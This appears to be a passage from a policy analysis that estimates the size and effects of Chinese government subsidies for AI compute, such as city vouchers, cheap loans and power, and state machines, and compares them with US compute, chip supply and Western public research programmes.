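ByteDance is private, and estimates of its spending differ widely. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its plan and would give domestic chips a larger share. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* put the new figure at over 200 billion yuan, up from 160 billion. In the same month, a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) put it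 at 400 to 500 billion. ByteDance reviews these plans at least every quarter, so neither figure is firm.

The three carriers invested 117.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but much of it went into phone and broadband networks. Their compute spending has to be worked out from the figures in Securities Daily, a state-owned financial newspaper:

- China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its compute network.
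- China Unicom spent 37% of 24.1 billion on compute, or 8.9 billion.
- China Telecom gave no amount, but its compute investment rose by 97% and the share of compute in its 32.4 billion rose by 24.6 percentage points. If its total spending was about the same a year earlier, the share must have risen from about 25% to 50%, which makes roughly 16 billion.

The total is about 40 billion yuan in six months, or 80 billion a year. The carriers' annual plans fit this estimate. Unicom plans to spend more than 35% of about 50 billion yuan on compute, according to RCR Wireless' *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending* (2026). China Mobile is cutting its total budget by 9.5% to 136.6 billion yuan while raising its compute network investment by 62.4%, according to ET Net.

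| Investor | Estimate for 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 200 |
| Tencent | 250 |
| ByteDance | 200–500 |
| Three carriers, compute only | 80 |
| Total | 730–1,030 |

The published voucher budgets equal 0.15–0.2% of this total, and the high guess of 9 billion yuan equals about 1%. The total is somewhat too high as a measure of spending on AI in China because it includes the three internet companies' offices, ordinary servers and data centres abroad, but it also leaves out Baidu, Huawei and every smaller company.

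Vouchers look more important when compared with the market for rented compute. If Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Beijing paid out their whole voucher budgets at their highest ordinary rates, they would support about 4.2 billion yuan of rentals. At SMM's composite price of 16.188 yuan per card-hour, that buys 260 million card-hours, or 18% of the 1.4 billion that customers used in 2025 by CAICT's count. The 18% figure is only a rough guide because the prices and usage come from different years. It suggests that vouchers can affect a good part of the rental market but have little effect on companies that build their own clusters.

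### Which state money is a subsidy

Economists measure a subsidy by how much better the terms a government gives a firm are than those the firm would get on the market. A voucher of 1 million yuan is therefore a subsidy of 1 million yuan, while a state bank's loan of 1 million yuan at the market interest rate is not a subsidy.

By this test, most of the carriers' 80 billion yuan is ordinary investment. China Mobile buys machines, rents them out and hopes to make a profit. The investment would be a subsidy if the state made the carriers accept a lower return than a private owner would, and there are some signs that it does. Securities Daily describes compute as one of six national networks that the state is planning as a whole, and China Telecom says it is building "moderately ahead" of demand. Unicom's compute investment rose by more than 80% in the first half, while its revenue from AI computing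 centres rose by 11% (China Unicom, 2026). However, revenue usually lags investment, and Alibaba and Tencent are also spending well ahead of their income.

State equity is similar. RAND mentions an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, about 55 billion yuan at the present exchange rate. Start-ups give up shares in return for this money, so the subsidy is only the extra amount the fund pays for the shares, or the lower return it accepts, compared with a private investor.

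The next table prices each kind of support for 2026. Apart from the published voucher budgets, the amounts are assumptions, chosen to show how large each item could be:

| Support | Assumption | Subsidy (billion yuan a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute vouchers | From the published budgets to the high guess | 1.5–9 |
| Free machine time | The Zhengzhou node gives away between 10% and all of its 100,000 cards, worth 5 yuan an hour each | 0.4–4.4 |
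| Cheap loans | 1.5 points off the interest on 100–400 billion yuan | 1.5–6 |
| Cheap electricity | Half price for centres drawing 1–3 gigawatts | 1.8–5.3 |
| Construction grants | 10% of centres costing 10–50 billion yuan | 1–5 |
| Carriers' investment | A return up to 3 points too low on 80 billion yuan | 0–2.4 |
| State AI fund | A return up to 5 points too low on 55 billion yuan | 0–2.8 |
| Total | | 6–35 |

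The estimated cost of the loan discounts is based on the 4 trillion yuan, or 800 billion a year, that state planners expect the national computing network to attract by 2030. It assumes that companies borrow half of this and that between a quarter and all of the loans get Hangzhou's maximum discount. The cost will grow because the discount applies every year to all outstanding loans, and by 2030 it could be several times as high.

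The table uses Zakaria's electricity price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, one gigawatt running all year costs about 3.5 billion yuan, so a 50% discount costs about 1.8 billion. If all of China's AI compute consisted of Ascend 910Cs, it would draw nearly 7 gigawatts at full load, and probably no more than half of that compute gets such a discount.

On these assumptions, the subsidies equal 0.6–5% of the year's investment. This understates their importance, because companies use a server for several years. If machines last five years and the same companies invested about 425 billion yuan in 2025, one year's share of the two years' purchases is a fifth, or 230–290 billion yuan, and the subsidies would be 2–15% of that. They would reach 15% only if every high assumption in the table were true.

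The table leaves out cheap land, aid to chip designers and factories, and the losses of underused state centres. A 1,000-card centre that sells 45% of its card-hours at 4.9 yuan each loses nearly 11 million yuan a year, so 200 of them would lose over 2 billion. If a centre charges less than its costs, some of that loss helps developers. The rest is public money spent on idle cards, which helps no AI developer.

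### Checking the estimate against company accounts

The large companies' accounts are consistent with the conclusion that they mostly pay for their own compute. Alibaba (2026) reports that its operations produced 15.69 billion yuan of cash in the September quarter, less than a third of its capital expenditure. It covered part of the gap by selling $10 billion of new shares in August. Its cloud business took in 60.97 billion yuan in the quarter, or about 244 billion at a yearly rate. If Alibaba Cloud received the five cities' entire voucher budgets, the money would make up 0.6% of that yearly figure.

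Tencent also pays suppliers in advance for compute. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without these prepayments, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The prepayments therefore came to 86 billion yuan in one quarter, more than 50 times the yearly voucher budgets. The estimate of Tencent's investment above excludes them, and some of the money will buy compute for later years.

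Start-ups have less cash and more reason to apply for every subsidy, but the caps keep the vouchers small relative to the compute bill of any developer that trains large models. A start-up that spends 1 billion yuan a year on compute could recover at most 10 million from Shenzhen or 20 million from Beijing E-Town, which is 1% or 2% of its spending.

The accounts of listed developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax are also unlikely to show all the support under "government grants". Shenzhen pays the voucher money to the provider, so the start-up has a lower compute bill. Where a city refunds the user, accounting rules let the company either show the refund as income or deduct it from its costs. Free time on a public machine may not appear in the accounts at all.

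### Where the leading developers get their compute

Alibaba gets much of its compute from its own data centres, including sites in the inland hubs. It also designs some of its own chips and, according to Liu, has installed more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu processors in its public cloud. The company benefits from whatever discounts local governments give on land and power, though neither side publishes them.

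Liu says DeepSeek uses inland centres too. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. This may be the same research as the study that found traces of Blackwell in the models' published parameters, so it should not count as separate evidence. It also does not show where the chips were.

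Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, is a similar case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of copying from Anthropic's model and of obtaining Nvidia GB300 servers. Liu finds the copying charge ambiguous, but writes that everyone in the industry knows about the use of compute abroad.

Renting chips abroad was legal for most of this period because the chips stayed outside China and US rules did not cover remote use. Engineers in Beijing could run their code in Malaysia. According to Liu, investment in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing. ByteDance has put more than $2.1 billion into Johor, and The Decoder reports that ByteDance also has a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Institute for Progress,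 a US think tank that Singh cites, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

The vouchers probably do not cover computing done abroad, because cities such as Shenzhen and Hangzhou accept only approved suppliers. Liu says developers go abroad mainly for pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, because it needs very stable chips and Chinese chips are still catching up. So the cities pay for little of this stage, which is the most expensive part of development.

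At least one leading Chinese developer has completed full training runs on about 10,000 domestic cards of the national machine in Zhengzhou. The price it paid is not public, but at 5 yuan per card-hour, two months on that many cards would cost about 70 million yuan. A 50% discount on that would be worth more than three times Shenzhen's largest voucher.

More developers may have to follow, since the US restricted remote access to advanced computing on 19 November 2026. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by spreading a job over several sites. It also covers renting through an intermediary, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Tencent told analysts that it now has less advanced compute available abroad and that the next version of its Hunyuan model may take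 longer, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026). Its cloud revenue should suffer less, because domestic chips can run most of its cloud services.

### A model of when a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Even a small subsidy can be worthwhile if it produces more value than it costs. Qian and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of one company that owns a large AI model and two competing firms that adapt it to their trade, such as two makers of legal software. The model has four steps:

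1. The owner of the AI model sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished product.
2. Each firm decides how much data to prepare and pay to train on. More data makes its product better.
3. The firms set their prices.
4. Customers buy more of a product if it is better or cheaper than its rival.

If a firm uses V units of data, the owner's computing cost is C × V² and the firm's own cost of cleaning the data is D × V². Both costs rise faster than the amount of data. The government pays a share of the computing cost. Consumers always gain, because the owner lowers its price for fine-tuning and the products improve. But Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective only if the consumers' gain exceeds the public money, and this requires that

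C + 2D < a threshold

The threshold depends on how strongly the two firms compete. Data costs count twice because each extra unit a firm has to clean lowers what it will pay for every unit, not just the last one.

If the two firms don't compete at all, the formulas become much simpler and the threshold is exactly 1. Take C = 0.2 and D = 0.3, which gives 0.8, and set the quality of the original model to zero. The results at three subsidy rates, in the model's own units, are:

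| Share of computing cost paid | Data used per firm | Consumers' gain | Public cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.07 | 0.173 | 0.153 | +0.020 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.321 | 0.313 | +0.009 |
| 60% | 1.39 | 0.448 | 0.463 | −0.015 |

Without a subsidy, each firm would use 0.83 units of data. The net benefit is largest at a subsidy rate of one third. Above about 54%, the subsidy costs more than the benefit it produces, because it pays for fine-tuning that improves the products too little to justify the expense. If cleaning the data were more expensive, with D = 0.5, the sum would be 1.2 and no subsidy rate would be worthwhile. A subsidy of one third would then cost 0.021 and give consumers a benefit of 0.016.

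The example uses invented costs, so it doesn't show that Shanghai's 30% is better than Shenzhen's 50%. Nobody has measured C and D for Chinese firms. The model suggests that subsidies can go from wasteful to worthwhile as computing becomes cheaper, but computing rents in China seem to have risen in 2026, which has the opposite effect. It also suggests that firms with badly organised data are poor candidates for a voucher.

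The model has other limits as a guide to China. It assumes that a single owner sells both the AI model and the computing, while a Chinese firm can download an open model and rent cards from many suppliers. It also assumes that the owner can always get more chips. Its test leaves out the companies' profits and any benefit to research, which is one of the main aims of the Chinese schemes. Finally, it assumes that no machines are idle. If a centre already has unused cards, the real cost of another card-hour is little more than the electricity, and a subsidy that fills the centre could be worthwhile even if it fails the model's test.

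### A model of who keeps the subsidy

In Qian and colleagues' model, the government subsidises the owner of the AI model, and the owner then earns most by lowering its price for fine-tuning. But when the government pays the customer instead, the owner may raise its price and keep part of the subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a two-period model. In the first period, a firm builds a product on the only AI model available. In the second, a competitor offers another AI model, and the firm can switch to it.

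The first developer chooses a high or low fee per use. It also chooses how open its AI model is, meaning how much it publishes to help customers adapt the model. Openness attracts customers, but a customer firm can reuse some of what it learns from the published material if it moves to the competitor. Experience with the first model instead makes staying cheaper. If this experience is valuable enough, the developer charges the low fee at first so that the firm uses the model a lot and then stays.

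A subsidy for each use can end this strategy. Customers use more, so the high fee becomes more profitable. With the values that Xu and colleagues use for their charts, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee 2.5 and the subsidy 0.5. When the developer changes from the low fee to the high one, the customer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. If the strength of learning is 0.183, the formulas give these results:

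| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| What the customer pays | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Openness (maximum 1.5) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Customer's work on adapting the model, first period | 3.41 | 2.07 |
| First developer's profit | 9.6 | 11.6 |

The customer is worse off, and welfare falls even before counting the public money. At these values, this happens only when the strength of learning is between 0.180 and 0.187, a small part of the model's range of 0 to about 0.26. Between 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy makes the first developer more open, and both developers, the customer and the users gain. Elsewhere the first developer keeps its strategy, and the subsidy lowers the customer's cost. The model therefore shows that a subsidy can backfire, but not that it usually does.

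Their analysis also applies to only some of the Chinese schemes. Xu and colleagues study subsidies for using a finished AI model, such as token vouchers, and say that infrastructure grants and allocations of computing time need a separate analysis. They assume that the developer has one customer, who receives the subsidy, and can choose between only two fees. A Chinese cloud company has many customers without vouchers and would lose some of them if it raised its public price. The closest match is the Token zone in Hangzhou's Binjiang district, which has a single supplier. Even there, the supplier would have to raise prices only for firms in the zone, which the district could easily notice.

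How much of a voucher benefits users who rent chips probably depends more on the supply of cards than on any one seller's strategy. If every user of A100s received a 30% voucher and no more cards were available, users would bid up the rent from 6.51 to as much as 9.30 yuan an hour. At 9.30 yuan, they would still pay 6.51 after the voucher, and the card owners would receive the whole subsidy. Xu and colleagues cite a study of US housing vouchers that found a similar effect, where a general increase in the vouchers raised rents and hardly improved the homes. Real compute vouchers cover only part of the market, so they should raise rents less. The effect should be smallest at a half-empty centre with usable chips, whose owner would rather rent out an idle card at the old price than raise the rent and lose the customer.

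## What the subsidies change between Chinese and Western developers

Subsidies worth at most 35 billion yuan a year do little to narrow the gap between the leading AI developers of China and the United States. The US has roughly five to seven times as much compute, and its lead is growing. The subsidies matter more to Chinese start-ups, universities and ordinary firms. A start-up with some money of its own can get more public help with its compute bill in Shenzhen than in most of the West.

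### The gap in compute

The US had 68.9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, China 14.5%, Europe 6.1% and Japan 1.2%, according to Guo, who gives no source. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, an article for the consultancy Sinolytics, gives about 70% for the US and 15% for China, citing Epoch AI. Guo's figures probably come from Epoch AI too, and their decimals make them look more precise than they are. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, warns that the data include only verified Chinese systems and so give a lower bound for China.

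Epoch AI has since used a different method, estimating where new chips went from customs records and data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, so the average chip there was little more than half as fast as the world average.

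Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Analysts often express a country's total in H100 equivalents, which means dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. An H100 does about 1 PFLOPS in FP16, so the official Chinese figures convert easily:

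| Estimate | Million H100 equivalents | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | 2.6 | End of September 2026 | Registered machines in China |
| ChinaTalk, from chip supplies | 2.7 | April 2026 | Includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | 2.8 | April 2026 | The work that Chinese AI services need |
| Institute for Progress | 4.6 | October 2026 | Includes about 1 million rented abroad |

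The two ChinaTalk figures agree closely, but this is weak evidence because one of them depends heavily on a single assumption. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that China's AI services and training runs would need about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment. At 30%, the estimated total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

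ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 to one for training alone. China's chips are also scattered over many smaller clusters, which makes it harder to use them together on one large model.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which must therefore hold the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. MIIT's total for the whole of China is little more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

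Epoch AI's analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove and inferred the power supply and the number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they then compared the result with the size of the substation and the backup generators. Local officials say that the whole Horinger zone has 146 EFLOPS of AI compute, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), so Huawei's campus would account for a little over half.

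### The gap in models

The gap between models is much smaller. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that in mid-2026 the leading Chinese systems were three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models, whose developers do not release the parameters. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, gives a gap of six and a half months. The Institute for Progress gives the same figure, so both probably rely on one estimate.

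Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict this. It put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and described the gap as effectively closed, according to The News' *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the leading Chinese model. On this kind of rating scale, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons.

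Visitors to such a site mostly ask short questions, on which two good models look alike even when one is better at harder work. A joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had much weaker cyber capabilities than the newest US models.

Heffernan also describes a calculation by the Institute for Progress that 16 times the training compute should give the US a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The subsidies equal 2–15% of the yearly cost of the largest investors' machines. If every yuan bought extra training compute for the leading developers, 15% more compute would shorten the American lead by about 20 days, and 2% more by about three days. This overstates the subsidies' effect, since most of the money goes to other users. The estimate is also rough, because nobody can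 observe how many months of lead a given amount of compute provides.

By comparison, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expects the November 2026 US rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to have a much larger effect, if the Commerce Department enforces it.

### Four accounts of what the policy does

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes the building of AI centres as a state campaign for lasting advantage and argues that market demand doesn't explain its scale. The report comes from Strider, which sells intelligence on risks from foreign states, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. The central government had aimed for 105 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025, but Strider found 350 EFLOPS in operation and another 395 EFLOPS announced. Local governments also provide vouchers, cleaned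 data and payments for approved models. Because the state owns or directs so much of this, it can steer the whole system towards its priorities, including the army's.

Chinese state media make a similar point approvingly. In August 2026, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) cited Chinese experts who called Ulanqab's data centre cluster a display of the country's institutional advantages.

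RAND's researchers give the state a smaller role, arguing that private companies drive most of China's progress and that public money adds talent, capital and some cheap compute to an industry that was already strong. They accept that some of the money is wasted and expect China to remain at least a close second to the US. In April 2026 their lead author, Kyle Chan (2026), now at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that America would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to artificial general intelligence. Chan thinks Chinese officials are instead competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

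The Foreign Policy Research Institute reads the vouchers as a policy for spreading AI through the economy, and points out that Beijing's form for model vouchers lists industries from education and justice to landscaping. Its argument rests on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a fellow of the institute, who holds that a country's power depends less on inventing a general-purpose technology than on using it widely. On this view, a small voucher is enough because a clinic or a factory doesn't need to train a leading model. The institute also sees the vouchers as part of an older pattern in which the central government names a priority, cities compete with subsidies, and strong companies emerge, as happened in solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

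*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, the US government commission that studies the economic and security relationship with China, says that factories using AI produce data that can be used to build better models. Export controls on chips have little effect on this process.

ChinaTalk and, more bluntly, China's own press have argued that much of the construction is misdirected. The weekly *China Economic* found in 2025 that several poorer regions had built centres before finding customers. *Science and Technology Daily* described a mostly unused centre that a western city had put more than 20 kilometres outside town for the cool air and cheap land. According to ChinaTalk, the poorest provinces may lose most because they keep the debt.

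These accounts are partly compatible, since a policy can waste money in Gansu, help a clinic in Hangzhou and make no difference to DeepSeek. But they differ on who uses the machines and what would have happened without the subsidies.

### Money or chips

For the largest developers, chips are scarcer than money. Tencent can pay for far more compute than it can get. When the first city voucher schemes appeared, Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, noted that vouchers address the cost barrier but not the scarcity, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*.

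The scarcity of AI cards in China will last despite subsidies for renting them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. AI cards need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor, and Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

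American licensing decisions matter more than the subsidies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia sold China far fewer and has now stopped shipping them.

Electricity isn't the limit either. At Horinger's price of about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, powering Huawei's $6.4 billion campus all year would cost only around $80 million.

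For smaller users, price is a tighter limit than chip supply, so vouchers and free computing time help them. Chan notes that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips, and a university group that wants four cards for a few months can usually find them if it can pay.

But while good chips are scarce, subsidies mostly decide who gets them, and some go to centres without customers. If a tenth of the country's 2.6 million H100 equivalents sat in such centres, that would be 260,000, more than three times as many as at Huawei's Horinger campus. RAND's criticism of inefficient allocation and ChinaTalk's criticism of misdirected building are strongest here, because the waste ties up chips that China can't easily replace.

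### Which subsidised users build leading models

Few of the firms that receive vouchers can be training leading models. In March 2025, Shenzhen distributed its first batch of training vouchers, worth nearly 200 million yuan, to about 40 firms, according to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026). That is an average of 5 million yuan each, which supports a 10 million yuan contract at a 50% subsidy rate. At 19 yuan per card-hour, roughly the current rent for an H200, such a contract buys about 530,000 card-hours, less than a fifth of the number used in the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in 2024.

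Developers of leading Chinese models get most of their best compute outside the subsidised centres. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of all Chinese compute and a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s.

These companies probably receive more support through sites and power than through vouchers. DeepSeek wants to add 1 gigawatt of data centres in Ulanqab, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Global Times. Halving the electricity price for a site that size would save DeepSeek about 1.8 billion yuan a year at full load, 180 times Shenzhen's largest voucher. Nobody has published such a discount, and DeepSeek may pay the ordinary rate. Even that saving would be small compared with the cost of the site's chips.

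The unnamed developer that trained on 10,000 cards in Zhengzhou is the clearest case of a leading company using a state-subsidised machine. Meituan, the food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, training on domestic chips is further along than most outsiders assumed, but that would not show that the state paid for any of Meituan's training.

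Support therefore reaches some leading developers, but seldom in amounts that would change what they can train. Strider and SCSP's account depends on support having a larger effect than this, and the evidence so far fits RAND's account better.

### People and methods

Cheap research compute could help the leading companies indirectly by helping to train the people they hire. According to Sun, 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours says that more of them now stay in the country to work. In Stanford's index, China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the US fell from 64 to 46.

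Two leading start-ups also have founders who worked on a large-model project at a state institute. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ran the project, called Wu Dao, in 2020 and 2021. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led it, helped to found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, later founded Moonshot. The project gave both men experience with models of a size that few people in China had worked with at the time.

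Today's subsidies are harder to credit with the same effect. Wu Dao was one concentrated project, whereas a typical academic paper uses four GPUs, and a good student in most countries can learn on that many. China's strength in mathematics and engineering degrees is also much older than its AI centres. Peng Cheng Laboratory taught visiting teams to work on Huawei's chips, but that skill is less useful to a company that trains mainly on Nvidia's. It will become more valuable if the American rule on rented chips holds.

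The best-known methods come from the companies. DeepSeek developed sparse attention, which lets a model compare each new token with a selection of the earlier ones instead of all of them, and Zhipu has adopted it. Moonshot built its own form of attention that uses less compute on very long texts. Chan explains this work as a response to the lack of chips. The companies publish their methods, so ideas already move between them without a state laboratory as an intermediary. Public compute contributes earlier, when people are still learning the field, and nobody has measured that contribution.

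### Domestic chips and dependence

Chinese makers supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, about half of that from Huawei, according to IDC figures in Chan's testimony. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market. The timing suggests that American export controls drove this shift more than Chinese subsidies did. Huawei has passed Nvidia as the leading source of rated computing speed in China, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes to a pause in official Nvidia exports.

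State orders have probably helped Huawei find faults early. Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. However, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI found the chips' software unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

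Sun, writing on the legal site Lawfare, thinks that the vouchers and the export controls reinforce each other, so tighter controls would strengthen the system they are meant to weaken. Beijing's E-Town zone, by Sun's account, refunds 40% of the rent on domestic chips and 30% on others, and Hangzhou has a similar difference. A firm that takes the better rate adapts its software to Chinese hardware and then finds it expensive to leave. American controls make foreign chips scarcer, so more firms take the domestic offer, and as they come to depend on it they have more reason to do what the state wants.

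The argument is plausible for small firms that sell mainly in China, but its weak point is that the incentive is small. Ten percentage points on a 20-million-yuan contract are 2 million yuan, and Shanghai, Shenzhen and Jiangxi pay the same rate for any chip. The leading laboratories could have taken the domestic discount but rented Nvidia chips abroad. Sun also concedes that the loop works only as long as domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models. That condition will be tested in 2027, when developers who lose their machines in Malaysia under the American rule will have to decide whether Huawei's new chips are an adequate substitute.

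### Military use

Strider's evidence on the army consists mostly of links between organisations. It identified 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers of 207 AI centres, and added their parent companies to reach 856 organisations. Of these, 88 have a documented tie to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the defence industry or an American restricted list:

- 59 have ties to the PLA, for example as registered suppliers.
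- 53 have ties to the defence industry.
- 29 have dealings with an organisation on a US list.

Some organisations fall into more than one of these groups. The 88 are about a tenth of the total, and their ties vary. A registered supplier may sell the army weapons software or office telephone lines. Joint research is a closer link, and 25 of the 318 direct participants had worked on AI with a PLA-affiliated institute since 2017. One of them, China Telecom, published a paper in 2025 with the army's National University of Defense Technology on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. But 18 of those 25 had also worked with organisations in the US, its close allies or Japan, so a joint paper alone doesn't make a company a military contractor.

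The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center is the most direct case. It advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, military databases and combat data analysis, but this does not show whether the army has bought any of them. Strider also says that Huawei helped set up the centre, but describes it as running on DCU accelerators, which Huawei does not make, so the description may combine two facilities in the city.

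Strider's other case is an underwater centre off Hainan. Its owners include Highlander, which the US put under export restrictions in 2022, and Sinnet, a registered supplier to the PLA. The centre's 2,000 PFLOPS make up less than 0.1% of China's AI compute.

There is no published figure for how many subsidised card-hours the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses, and even a figure near zero would not rule out a military benefit from the subsidies. Running a finished model in a drone or a command post takes few cards. The PLA can also download the same open models as everyone else, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute expects it to draw directly on civilian models and robotics.

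State centres could in one respect matter more to the army than to a commercial developer, because a military laboratory can't easily rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and would not send secret data there. Its work would naturally run on domestic machines under state control. Under the central plan, this capacity is meant to serve security as well as growth. But the extent of military use inside the centres is unknown, and Strider and SCSP's conclusion that the army is a "central beneficiary" goes further than their evidence.

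### Public compute for researchers in the West

Western governments give researchers compute too, usually as free time on a public machine, and they seldom pay part of a commercial bill.

| Programme | Capacity | Price to the user | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), pilot since January 2024 | No machine of its own; time on federal computers and credits from companies | Free | US researchers and teachers; small firms with a federal grant |
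| EU AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; the largest machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Free for research and innovation | Researchers, start-ups and small firms |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | Mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips | Free | British researchers and some small firms |
| National Supercomputing Internet, Zhengzhou | More than 100,000 domestic cards | First 200 card-hours free | Anyone who registers |
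| Shenzhen training voucher | Any registered provider | Half the rent, up to 10 million yuan | Local firms, universities and institutes |

Britain's and China's advertised computing speeds are not comparable because they are based on different number formats. Britain rates Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops of "AI performance". That is about 4 petaflops per chip, so the figure must be based on 8-bit numbers and skipping zeros. In FP16, the format China uses, the machine reaches about 5.4 exaflops. Japan's ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025, is also rated in FP16. Prabhakar and colleagues report that it has 6,128 H200 chips and a speed of 6.22 exaflops.

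China has more public machines. Europe's largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24 EFLOPS in FP16. The Zhengzhou node has four times as many cards as JUPITER, so it would have twice the capacity even if its average card were half as fast. The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories, with around 100,000 advanced chips each, would be faster than Zhengzhou if governments and investors pay for them.

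How useful the subsidies are depends on the size of the job. The EU's AI Factories, which opened in 2025, offer beginners up to 5,000 GPU-hours and have a second level of up to 50,000. Zhengzhou's free package is 200 card-hours, a twenty-fifth of the maximum for EU beginners. A typical academic project on foundation models needs about 11,800 hours. A European team that wins second-level time can finish such a project for free on Nvidia hardware, while a Chinese team would have to pay or win one of the larger allocations, whose terms are not public. However, the European team has to wait for a decision and may be refused, while a Chinese student can start using the free package on the day of registration.

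Start-ups with investors do better in Shenzhen than in Europe. The European offer of 50,000 GPU-hours is worth about 950,000 yuan at 19 yuan an hour, less than a tenth of Shenzhen's largest voucher. But the voucher goes only to firms that can pay the other 10 million yuan themselves, so a founder without money would prefer the European offer.

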